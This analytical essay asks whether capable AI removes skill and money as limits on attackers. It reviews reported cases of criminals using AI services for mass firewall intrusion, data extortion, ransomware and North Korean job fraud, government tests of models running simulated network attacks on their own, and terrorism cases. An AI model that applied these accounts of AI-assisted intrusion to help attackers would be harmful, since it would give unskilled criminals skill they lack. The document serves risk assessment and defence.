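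Computer crime is therefore the clearest available test of whether AI makes up for missing skill, but it is an imperfect one. Before AI, criminals who couldn't program could already buy some of the skill they lacked, as ready-made malicious software and stolen passwords. Most computer criminals also want money, not deaths, so their record shows what an unskilled person can now do on a computer but not how many people he could hurt.

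### Six hundred firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by the security staff of Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes the case that fits the question best. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries. Firewalls are devices that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon's investigators judged that the intruder had low to medium technical ability, probably wanted money, and had no known state support.

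The owners had left the firewalls reachable from the internet with weak passwords and no second login check, so the intruder did not need to find a flaw in them. The intruder used at least two commercial AI services to help write the software and plan the work. In several organisations the intruder also copied complete sets of account credentials and targeted the backups, which criminals often do before locking an organisation's files for ransom. AWS does not report any ransom demand. The figure of 600 counts devices entered, not organisations seriously harmed, and some organisations owned several of the devices.

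AWS doesn't say what the campaign cost. The intruder relied heavily on free, open-source tools, and the known expenses were AI services and a small number of servers. Six weeks of that probably cost no more than a few thousand dollars, though this is a guess. Most of the European jihadist cells that Oftedal studied could have afforded that much.

The intruder mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest, automated attacks. In their notes, they recorded target after target with up-to-date software or closed entry points, and called one victim's main systems "well-protected". The AI gave technically accurate instructions, but the intruder could not adapt them when a network differed from the plan, or work out why an attack had failed. Ouagrham-Gormley predicts that novices in biology would have much the same difficulties.

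In computer crime, this weakness hinders the attacker much less. A novice whose cell culture dies has lost weeks, whereas this intruder moved on to an easier target. Someone whose software makes 60,000 attempts gets into 600 systems even if only one attempt in 100 works. Many quick attempts can therefore make up for poor skill, as long as there are enough badly protected targets. They don't help someone who wants to break into one particular, well-defended system.

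AWS thinks an operation of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. This is an informed judgement, because nobody can observe the same intruder working without AI. Criminals were exploiting weak passwords long before chatbots existed, and the intruder might have breached some of these firewalls without AI. The amount of custom software is harder to explain without AI, although much of it was crude and broke in unusual conditions. An official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, gave a similar view in *Securing the age of AI*, an interview for the computing society BCS. The official said that AI lets more people attempt attacks, but that attackers move "faster, not necessarily smarter".

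Amazon learned so much because the intruder had left attack plans, victims' data and source code unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach. AI did not prevent this elementary mistake, and poor secrecy also exposed many of the militants in Kenney's research. The best-documented intruder was therefore unusually careless, and a more careful person with the same tools would have left investigators less to study.

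### An extortionist and a ransomware seller

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude worked inside the victims' networks, helped decide which data to take, and analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand.

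The case is weaker evidence about low-skilled people than it may seem. Anthropic calls the operation "sophisticated", and the criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests some experience. AI probably saved this person a lot of work, and Anthropic says a single operator can now have the effect of a whole team. Anthropic does not report what the criminal spent or whether anyone paid. Its simulated work summary lists abandoned commercial targets, but Anthropic doesn't explain why the criminal gave up on them.

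Another case in the report involves a much less skilled person in Britain, who sold ransomware on criminal forums from at least January 2025. Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay, and the seller's three products cost between $400 and $1,200. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes the seller as having "only basic coding skills", and the full report says the seller appeared unable to write the difficult parts or fix faults without Claude. Anthropic's analysts thought the software was capable, but they give no number of buyers or victims, so we can't tell from this case how much harm it did.

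The buyers needed even less skill than the seller, but people who could not write ransomware could already buy it. The main change was in who could supply it. More suppliers could mean lower prices and more buyers, although buying from a seller who doesn't understand the product is risky, and Reuter's work on illegal markets is a reminder that buyers cannot go to court for a refund.

The seller's competence was also easier to lose than a programmer's. Anthropic banned the account, and someone who depends on a model for every repair then has to find another model or stop. Finding another model is easier than finding another willing specialist, but the company can still interrupt the crime in a way it couldn't if the seller had learned to program.

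Bans work best when they come early. In October 2024 Anthropic's automatic checks blocked two of four accounts that a North Korean hacking group had just opened, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a request. But its wider campaign continued, and outside researchers have since counted more than 140 victims.

### What states do with the same tools

In the same report, Anthropic describes an apparently Chinese group that used Claude for nine months against important Vietnamese organisations. The group seems to have broken into large telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic attributes the campaign to China because of the group's language, methods and choice of targets. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive.

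The Chinese group used Claude in 12 of the 14 attack stages in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue. The firewall intruder AWS described also used AI at every stage, so the extent of AI use does not explain the difference between the two campaigns. The Chinese group already had expertise in several kinds of computer system and apparently chose its victims for their intelligence value. It targeted one country for nine months, whereas the firewall intruder took whatever was open and left when the work became difficult. Existing skill and time to persist probably account for most of the difference, though the report cannot show how well the group would have done without Claude.

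North Korea's remote workers show that a state can also be short of skill. They take programming jobs at Western technology companies under false identities, and their wages help pay for the country's weapons programmes. They used to train for years at elite universities, so the regime, according to Anthropic, "could only deploy as many workers as it could extensively train". Anthropic now sees workers in these jobs who seem unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude. About 80 per cent of their Claude use looked like the daily work of people with jobs.

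This account concerns fraud rather than intrusion, but it is one of the clearest descriptions of AI relieving a binding constraint. North Korea already had the motive and the organisation but lacked trained people. Anthropic's claim that AI has "effectively removed" this limit is too strong for the evidence, however. The company sees only workers who use its model, and those who need the most help are likely to use it most. It also does not say whether the total number of workers has grown.

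AI also helps skilled people. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking developer who understood the inner workings of Windows well but relied on Claude to write malicious software. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude producing the code. AI saved time by doing work that the developer probably could have learned to do.

### A simulated network with no defenders

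The firewall intruder's main weakness was that they could not adapt inside an unfamiliar network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether a model can do this by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes an exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

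Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish the whole attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In early 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises that AISI uses to test single skills, but Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

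Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 per cent, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less than their scores suggest. But even one success shows that the model could do the whole job without a skilled person guiding it.

AISI gives the limit on each attempt as 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, but does not give a price in these two accounts. At an assumed average of $2 per million tokens, an attempt that used the full limit would cost $200, and if three in ten succeed, each success would cost about $670. At $20 per million, also an assumed price, each success would cost about $6,700. A human expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the same 20 hours, so the model may not be much cheaper, and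 its advantage to a criminal is that he doesn't have to recruit an expert.

The simulations leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI started the model inside the network, which had weaknesses for it to find. Nobody was watching, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. To see how much this could matter, suppose that each of the 32 steps carries a 5 per cent chance of an alert that leads defenders to shut the attack down. The chance of getting through every step unnoticed is

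0.95³² ≈ 0.19.

A model that finishes six times in ten without defenders would then finish only about 12 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent chance per step, it would finish about 43 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real chance per step, and it would differ greatly between a small firm that never reads its security logs and a bank with staff on watch all night. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it is building exercises with active defences to find out.

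For low-skilled criminals, though, the undefended case is the relevant one. The intruder AWS described got into hundreds of badly protected networks, and a model that can navigate such a network on its own would supply much of the skill these criminals lack. It might not have helped against the well-maintained targets, where the intruder found no weakness to exploit.

AISI also estimates the longest computer security task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Its November 2025 estimate had been a doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. However, the test had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed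 all of them every time, so the test can no longer show where the model would begin to fail.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* discusses the sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of computer security tests, yet its launch did not cause a catastrophe. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but a lack of disaster in the first weeks is compatible with a steady rise in smaller crimes. OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped some criminals, others may not have known what the model could do, and a data theft can take months to come to light.

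Defenders can use these models too. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, describes using them to strengthen systems and detect threats. Whether defenders can keep up with attackers this way probably depends on the organisation. A large company can use a model to search its own software for faults, but an organisation that has not changed a weak password is unlikely to do so.

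There are signs that attackers will not always depend on such neglect. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed "zero-day", an attack on a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Prompt updates, which defeated the firewall intruder several times, do not help against such a flaw. The article does not identify the attackers, so it doesn't show that a low-skilled person could have run the campaign. The NCSC warns that "technical surprise is likely" in its assessment of AI's effect on computer intrusion up to 2027.

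### Which attackers gain most?

Individual cases can't show whether amateurs gain more from AI than experts do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by modelling nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) to espionage by the most capable states. Each model uses the same kind of formula as Kempkey and colleagues, but splits attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker, and measures severity in dollars.

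An attacker must complete every necessary step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With ten steps and an 80 per cent chance at each, an attack succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 85 per cent, the attack succeeds about 20 per cent of the time, so a little help at every step nearly doubles the chance of success. But if one step is almost impossible, help with the others raises the overall chance very little. The aeroplane club without a welder had this problem, and so did the firewall intruder on well-maintained networks.

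With the AI available in autumn 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine models. The estimate for amateur phishing rose most, on the reasoning that AI can write convincing personal messages and gather information about victims. Otherwise, Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones. In the ransomware models, AI increased the number of criminals attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones, as one would expect if AI mostly helped people reach easy targets.

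The firewall case fits less well with the finding that the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a rise in harm. The estimates produced that result partly because they assumed that the police and a shortage of equipment would hold criminals back. The intruder AWS reported seems to have gained most from trying so many targets, although one case does not refute a model of many criminals.

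These numbers depend heavily on judgement. Murray and colleagues invited 43 security experts, and the nine who agreed estimated AI's effect for only one risk model, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight risk models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates by playing five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values. Where both made estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase in harm than Claude did, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. The human experts also disagreed widely with each other, and one, apparently by mistake, gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the starting value without it.

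The finding about amateurs is especially uncertain. The estimators judged what AI could do from its scores on two sets of hacking exercises, neither of which tests whether a model can deceive people. Phishing depends mostly on deception, so the largest estimated gain is also among those the evidence fits worst. AI appeared to reduce the harm from top-level espionage, but Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the way the language model handled uncertainty, so it would be unwise to conclude that states gain least.

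The models also assume that attackers can use everything the AI can do and that defenders do nothing new in response. Both assumptions probably make the estimates too high, but the gap between the human and machine estimates suggests some may be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models are more useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about.

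*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula to AI companies' safety thresholds so that people can compare them by expected harm. It starts from an estimate that computer crime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints reporting $16.6 billion in losses, or about $19,300 per complaint. The global estimate is about 30 times larger because it covers more countries, unreported crimes and the cost of defence. Because its range is so wide, a 1 per cent increase in the world's losses from AI could mean anywhere between $1 billion and $10 billion of extra harm a year.

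Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how a company releases its model. Access through a public service counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and a model that anyone can download and modify may count as more than 1. They describe these and their other settings as assumptions "for illustration". The adjustment could matter a great deal for low-skilled criminals, who depend on whatever they can easily obtain, and less for a state that can build its own tools.

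They compare their results with laws in California and New York, which treat a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. California's law counts the damage from a single incident. The criminals in these reports attacked many separate victims, so the total harm from people like them could exceed $1 billion a year without any one incident coming close to that threshold.

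## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares seven cases, including ones as different as the intrusion into 600 firewalls and the hijacking of four airliners. For each case, it shows how much money the actors had, what they could do, what they could obtain, and what stopped them from doing more. An (e) marks a cell that rests on an estimate or an inference. The table leaves out the volunteers in Active Site's laboratory trial because they weren't trying to harm anyone.

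| Case | Money available | Money spent | Competence | Access | Harm done | What stopped the actor from doing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks | About $30 million a year across al-Qaeda (e) | $400,000 to $500,000 (e) | Four adequate pilots, and camps that selected recruits | Lawful flying lessons and tickets; some recruits could not enter the US | Nearly 3,000 deaths | Too few pilots with visas (e) |
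| European jihadist cells, 1994–2013 | Wages, savings, small crimes; almost a third short of money (e) | Under $10,000 for 30 of 40 cells (e) | Mostly weak, sometimes helped by training abroad (e) | Ordinary goods; explosives mainly through criminal contacts (e) | Most launched no attack; 191 deaths in Madrid, 52 in London | Arrests, and bombs that failed |
| Aum Shinrikyo | About $1 billion in 1995 (e) | Millions of dollars on weapons (e) | Good in chemistry, poor in biology | Land, laboratories and chemicals; probably no harmful strain of anthrax (e) | About 20 deaths from sarin; none known from biology | Lack of biological skill (e); the arrests of 1995 |
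| Anthrax letters, on the official account | A government salary (e) | A few hundred dollars (e) | Expert (e) | An Army laboratory (e) | 5 deaths, 17 other illnesses | Unknown; perhaps the sender wanted no more (e) |
| Boko Haram | Taxes, ransoms and robbery; total unknown | Unknown | Experienced fighters, some engineers, AI units (e) | Territory at times, and captured weapons | More than 35,000 deaths in the insurgency (e) | Government forces (e) |
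| Lone attackers who consulted chatbots (Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Pirkkala) | Personal means (e) | Unknown, probably little (e) | From a schoolboy to a special forces soldier | Ordinary goods; in one case, allegedly, chemicals from an accomplice | Two attackers died; at least 11 other people hurt | Crude devices, an empty clinic, the attackers' own deaths (e) |
| Firewall intruder | Probably little (e) | A few thousand dollars at most (e) | Low to medium (e) | An internet connection | More than 600 devices entered; losses unknown | Well-maintained systems |

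Ranking the cases by money or by skill does not rank them by deaths. Aum was far richer than the London bombers but killed fewer people, and the anthrax sender was probably more expert than anyone else in the table. Peter Bergen of the think tank New America makes a similar comparison in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point. The gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 had no training from any terrorist group but killed about ten times as many people as the anthrax letters did.

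Part of the explanation is that some attackers operate an existing machine while others have to make a weapon. The Orlando gunman and the September 11 hijackers needed only enough skill to use what professional engineers had designed, built and tested, whereas Aum had to succeed at every stage itself.

Money does not appear in the last column. This is partly because of how plots come to light, so its absence is weaker evidence that competence is the binding constraint than it seems.

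### Where more money or more skill would have mattered

Extra money would probably have changed the result for some of the European cells. A member of one cell, who had gone to Sarajevo for weapons, said in an intercepted phone call that "the problem is we need more money". But more expensive plots did not reliably succeed. Oftedal found only three plots that cost over $20,000: the Madrid bombings, a series of bombings in France in 1995 and 1996, and a plan to attack Strasbourg's Christmas market in 2000, which police stopped.

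Al-Qaeda was not short of money for September 11. The 9/11 Commission's staff, quoted in Reason, judged that if one source of funds had dried up, al-Qaeda "could have easily found enough money" for the plot elsewhere. It had more trouble at the border. The staff describe how officials refused entry to Mohamed al-Kahtani, a recruit who landed in Florida with $2,800 in cash to join the hijackers.

More skill would have helped the Glasgow attackers and Aum's biologists, and would have let the firewall intruder into some of the networks that kept them out. It would also have helped al-Qaeda's biological programme. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, writes that al-Qaeda paid a Pakistani microbiologist to buy equipment and obtain a harmful strain of anthrax, and that he failed. The man in charge of the work, who had a bachelor's degree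 and had tested blood and urine as an army medical technician, achieved nothing.

This programme is a useful comparison with the hijackings because al-Qaeda ran both at about the same time, with the same leaders, funds and safe haven. The hijackers could pay for lessons at flying schools open to the public, but al-Qaeda's money bought very little for the biological weapons programme because nobody openly sells what such a programme needs.

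Aum's biological failure is harder to assign to a single shortage. Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, thinks Aum failed mainly because it never had a harmful strain, and secondarily because it lacked competent staff. Danzig and his colleagues give more weight to skill. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a competent microbiologist would not have built a programme on harmless material. Secrecy also reduced the cult's access to material. According to Bleek, it avoided lawful suppliers because it feared the police could trace an order.

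When a group has several shortages at once, fixing one of them may achieve almost nothing. Suppose the group must get past three independent obstacles and has a one-in-ten chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. If a new recruit removes one obstacle completely, the chance rises to one in 100, so the group will still almost certainly fail. Aum faced several obstacles of this kind, so changing its result would have taken several kinds of skill at once, and probably better access too.

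For Boko Haram and the lone attackers there is too little evidence to say which shortage mattered more.

### When organisation mattered more than either

Al-Qaeda found its fourth pilot because its camps recorded what recruits could do. Aum had many educated members but could not use them in this way. Endo told two senior colleagues that he had mastered a difficult laboratory technique in two weeks. Leitenberg writes that a postdoctoral researcher at a Japanese laboratory had failed at the same technique for six months and had to go to Paris for training. The two colleagues, a metallurgist and a doctor, had no responsibility for the biological work and were badly placed to doubt Endo's claim.

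A violent group that recruits a specialist may be unable to judge his competence. Leitenberg describes an insurgent network in Iraq that set out in late 2003 to make chemical weapons. It recruited two chemists in turn, and sympathetic businessmen bought supplies for them. Both chemists proved incompetent, and investigators had broken up the network by June 2004. The network had money, supplies and chemists who looked qualified, but nobody in it could judge whether they were competent.

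Hierarchy hampered Aum, but it seems to have helped Boko Haram adopt chatbots quickly, because commanders could create units and order people to attend training. Antonia Juelich told AFP that the group had "really institutionalised" AI (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*).

Organisation matters less when one person can do all the work, as Kaczynski did and as Ivins did if he sent the anthrax letters, but the harm is then limited to what one person can do.

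### How the sample misleads

The cases are mostly plots that somebody discovered, which makes money look less important than it is. Suppose 100 groups want to carry out a bombing. Fifty give up because they cannot afford it, before they have done anything the police would notice. Of the rest, 40 fail for lack of skill and 10 succeed. Researchers would find 50 plots, 40 of which failed for lack of skill and none for lack of money, even though lack of money stopped more groups. The real numbers are unknown. The distortion is probably small for knife attacks, which almost anyone can afford, and larger for anything that needs a laboratory.

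Oftedal's sample is even narrower, because it leaves out 70 of the 110 cells in Nesser's chronologies, and some of those 70 may have lacked the money to get further.

Researchers also study successes more than failures. In 2006 Bergen and a colleague looked at 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that every mastermind had a university degree. This suggests that education helps, but the study covered only attacks that went ahead. The Glasgow attackers also had degrees, and their attack failed. Without comparing successes with failures, researchers cannot tell how much a degree improves a plot's chances.

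Quoted costs tend to be too low. Most omit training, and the lowest figures stay in circulation after better ones appear. *Le financement du terrorisme* (2018), from IEMed, a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, says the Madrid bombings cost $10,000 but in the same passage cites Oftedal's estimate of more than $20,000. Arrests lower the figures further. Al-Qaeda had set a limit of $50,000 for the 2001 plot against the American embassy in Paris, but police broke up the cell before it could spend that much.

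Good policing can also look like incompetence among attackers. If police stop a share d of plots, and a share s of the rest would succeed, the success rate that appears in the records is

(1 − d) × s.

If police stop 60 per cent of plots and half of the rest succeed, a country's recorded success rate is 20 per cent. The rate is the same in a country where police stop no plots but the attackers are so incompetent that only one plot in five succeeds. We can't tell the two countries apart from the rate alone, but case files sometimes show why a plot failed, as when a bomb malfunctions when the attacker tries to set it off.

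The same problem affects Oftedal's finding that self-financed cells carried out a larger share of their plots than cells with outside support. Outside support may have attracted the police without making the cells any less competent. With so few cells, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time even if the source of funding made no difference.

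Weak policing has the opposite effect, making attackers look more competent than they are. Lawfare, summarising a newspaper column on Danzig's research, reports that Japanese police had evidence Aum was making chemical weapons but could not prosecute because no law specifically banned making poison gas. With such a law, Aum might be remembered as a group that failed at chemistry as well.

The hardest problem is that very few people attempt mass harm. Leitenberg found no known case in which staff or material from the biological weapons programmes of the Soviet Union and Russia, Israel, Iran, China, Iraq or South Africa reached a terrorist group. Many people in those programmes had the competence and some had access, so their restraint does not show how difficult the weapons are to make.

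Bleek counts two attempts at an airborne biological weapon, one of which killed people. With only two cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. American planners relied on assumptions instead. Leitenberg complains that official risk models before 2018 assumed attackers already had a high-quality product, without discussing who could have made it.

The anthrax letters show another effect of small numbers. If the sender wanted to revive a vaccine programme, he may have stopped because he had succeeded. In that case, neither money, skill nor access limited the harm.

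### What each class of harm requires

**Knives, vehicles and guns.** These attacks need almost no money and little skill, so neither money nor competence is the binding constraint. The man who killed eight people with a vehicle in Manhattan in 2017 made no preparations that a bank or a teacher could have interrupted. Access matters for guns. Bergen points out that semi-automatic weapons are easy to get in the United States, and stricter laws in Europe may be one reason only one of the 12 lone attackers Europol counted in 2025 used a gun. Otherwise, the main limit is the number of people willing to carry out an attack.

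Forest, whose work Lucey summarises, argues that more complex weapons are less likely to succeed, which gives most groups a reason to choose simple ones. For example, a group that cares only about the number of deaths might expect a simple attack to succeed 60% of the time and kill five people, an average of three deaths. It might expect a complex weapon to succeed 1% of the time and kill 200, an average of two, so it would choose the simple attack. If its chance of success with the complex weapon rose to 2%, the average would be four deaths, and it would choose the complex weapon instead. These numbers are invented, and real groups have other motives, but the example shows that a small gain in competence could change which attacks people attempt as well as how often they succeed.

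**Homemade bombs.** Competence is usually the limit, as it was for the Glasgow attackers. Money often determines the size of the bomb, and whether the poorest cells can build one at all. Those cells are the most likely to be missing from the records, so competence is the main limit for most known cells but perhaps not for all would-be bombers.

The claim holds for September 11, a large coordinated attack, but only because al-Qaeda already had camps and donors, so it cannot safely be extended to smaller actors.

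For chemical weapons, the poor results of well-funded groups support the claim. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled and taxed more people than live in New York, but it produced only weak mustard gas. Leitenberg says this was apparently the work of a single French member, and he knows of no reported deaths from it. The group's predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, added chlorine to bombs in 2006 and 2007. The CIA officer who led operations against those bombers told Bergen that the blasts, not the chlorine, killed people.

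Everyone who got as far as a working chemical weapon had money and a place to work. None of the cases involves a poor but skilled chemist, so they cannot show whether a lack of money would have stopped one. The three ricin plots that Bergen lists, in Britain, Germany and India between 2003 and 2025, do not show this either. None of the plotters used the poison, but Indian police arrested one of them, a doctor, before he could.

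**Biological weapons.** Competence and access both limit small actors, and money cannot easily buy either in secret. Aum's failures, the official account of the anthrax letters and Active Site's trial all suggest this. But only the trial has a known number of failures, and it measured laboratory exercises rather than an attack.

In computer intrusion, competence limits attacks on well-maintained systems. Neglected systems take very little skill to break into, so the limit there is how many systems have weak passwords. Money matters less than in any other class except attacks with knives and vehicles. The evidence covers theft, extortion and spying, not intrusions meant to kill people.

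## Whether capable AI ends the protection of a small budget: argument and objections

Small budgets have protected the public mostly indirectly, because attackers who could pay for an attack could not also pay for years of training or repeated failures. If anyone can get expert help for the price of a subscription, much of that protection could disappear.

### The wish to kill and the ability to do it

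Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave an early version of this worry in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a 2000 Wired article about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had needed rare materials, closely guarded information or large-scale work. He expected the new technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and wrote that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them". In other words, he expected competence to become the only limit.

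He also pointed out that a bomb explodes once, whereas an engineered organism or machine may copy itself. If it does, the harm would no longer depend on the budget, because its maker pays nothing for the extra copies, while a bomber who wants to do twice the damage has to buy more explosive.

Joy was mainly worried about a skilled person who turns to violence. He recalled Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and creates a plague. Kaczynski had badly injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy thought people were lucky that the bomber was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. The anthrax letters, sent a year after he wrote, seemed to support his worry, but on the official account the sender used an Army laboratory as well as his knowledge, so knowledge alone was not enough.

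Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quotes the same passage in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) but leaves out the sentence about knowledge alone. He argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a good career to lose, and such people rarely want to kill strangers. Those who do want to kill often lack the discipline or the skill. A sufficiently capable model would give them the ability of a trained virologist, so attacks could become more common even if the wish to kill did not. Amodei compares this help to technical support talking a customer through a computer fault, but over weeks or months.

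Leitenberg found that the staff of state biological weapons programmes had the ability to help terrorists but are not known to have done so, which supports Amodei's account of motive. Amodei treats Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum as rare exceptions, and says they did not use contagious agents because they lacked the ability. That explanation fits Aum, but there is no sign that Kaczynski or Ivins ever wanted a contagious agent. If Ivins hoped to revive an anthrax vaccine, only anthrax would have served his purpose.

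Amodei runs a company that sells AI models, which gives him a reason to describe them as powerful. But he also uses the argument to ask for laws that would bind his own company, so dismissing it as advertising would be too simple.

### Why so many terrorists are educated

Many terrorists have degrees, which seems to conflict with the claim that motive and ability rarely occur in the same person. Amodei answers in a footnote that if an attack is difficult, the people who succeed at it must be capable, even if most people who want to attack are not.

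As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out a difficult attack and 50 of them are well trained. If 10 per cent of the trained people and 0.1 per cent of the others succeed, five trained people and about one of the others will succeed. Anyone studying the successful attackers would find that about five in six were well trained, although 95 per cent of those who wanted to attack were not. Amodei predicts that if AI removed the need for ability, a substantial number of less able people would begin to attack, as they already do in crimes such as school shootings.

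This is a good answer for successful attacks, such as the five in Bergen's study, whose masterminds all had degrees. Failed plots would be a better test, because a sample of them would not leave out incompetent plotters. If Amodei is right, failed plotters should be less educated than successful ones. The Glasgow attackers and Aum's biologists had degrees and failed, but these are only a few cases, and a degree is a poor measure of the relevant ability.

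In another footnote, Amodei calls Seiichi Endo the leader of Aum Shinrikyo. Shoko Asahara led the cult, and Endo led its biological programme. Amodei adds that Endo lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. He did lack the expertise, but he worked for a very rich group, and little in the record suggests that more money would have helped.

The mistake about the leader also hides the fact that Asahara could not judge Endo's work, which was part of what went wrong. He might have learned from a chatbot's accurate answers that the work was failing. An incompetent group with money could therefore gain a way to check its own experts, which a lone novice does not need.

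### A plan with ten steps

How much help would a model have to give? Take an invented plan with ten steps, all of which must succeed. If the attacker has a 60 per cent chance at each step, the whole plan works

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 per cent of the time. If a model raises the chance at every step to 80 per cent, the plan works

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or 10.7 per cent of the time. The model has made each step only a third more likely to succeed, yet the plan is nearly 18 times as likely to work, because the gains multiply. A trial that measured a single step would find an uplift of 1.33, which sounds harmless and is close to Hong and colleagues' uncertain estimate for a typical laboratory task.

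Now suppose that one step stays at 5 per cent whatever the model does, perhaps because it means obtaining something that suppliers will not sell to strangers. If the other nine steps are at 60 per cent, the plan works

0.05 × 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.0005,

or 0.05 per cent of the time. If they rise to 80 per cent, it works

0.05 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.0067,

or 0.67 per cent of the time. Even perfect help with the other nine steps could not raise the plan's chance above 5 per cent, because the weakest step caps the result.

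Both sides of the argument could cite this example, because the model makes the plan about 13 times as likely to work, but the plan still fails more than 99 times in 100. Which of these matters more depends on how many groups try. With two independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 0.1 per cent to 1.3 per cent. With 100, it rises from about 5 per cent to about 49 per cent. Amodei says that the motive to kill as many people as possible needs to appear only once. That is less worrying if a single attempt would almost certainly fail, but more worrying if AI also leads to many more attempts.

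Help with the other steps still raises the attacker's overall chance of success, because a 5 per cent step is not an absolute barrier, as the aeroplane club's missing welder was. But once those steps are at 80 per cent, an extra percentage point at the weakest step raises the overall chance 16 times as much as an extra point at any other, so help with the weakest step is still the most valuable.

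Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step in the same way when they consider biological misuse, but they explain that the product can understate the risk. An attacker may have several ways to get past a difficult step, and two independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give almost 10 per cent. Skill at different steps also tends to go together, so a team that gets past one is more likely to get past the next. And a step that is hard today may get easier, for instance as laboratories become more automated. They therefore treat the protection from the hardest steps as temporary and as something to monitor.

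They also decline to give numbers for biological attacks. Researchers can correct estimates about computer crime against thousands of recorded incidents, but have almost nothing to check estimates about biological attacks against.

### Patience and interest

Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent people may not want this kind of help. He suggests they may be put off because a biological attack could infect them, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't fit the military fantasies that many of them have. It would also take months, even with a model's help at every stage, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

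The cases give this some support. Almost anyone can carry out a stabbing, so if many people secretly wanted to kill strangers, Europol would presumably record far more stabbings than it does. Some people might want to kill only on a much larger scale, but there is little sign of them in the records.

Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". He argues that the motives of disturbed people can change for no visible reason, and notes that murderers copy each other. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change. A well-publicised attack of a new kind could be copied in the same way. He adds that ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were.

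The hijackers are a good example of patience, but they had support. Al-Qaeda had selected and paid them, and the pilots had instructors and companions for more than a year. Even so, Hazmi and Mihdhar gave up their flying lessons within months. A lone person working from a chatbot's advice would have to persist through many failures without a leader or a teacher.

AI might also reduce the patience a plan requires. It already does for work done on a computer, because a program can keep making attempts while its user sleeps. Physical work still takes someone's time, so the objection is stronger for biology than for computer crime.

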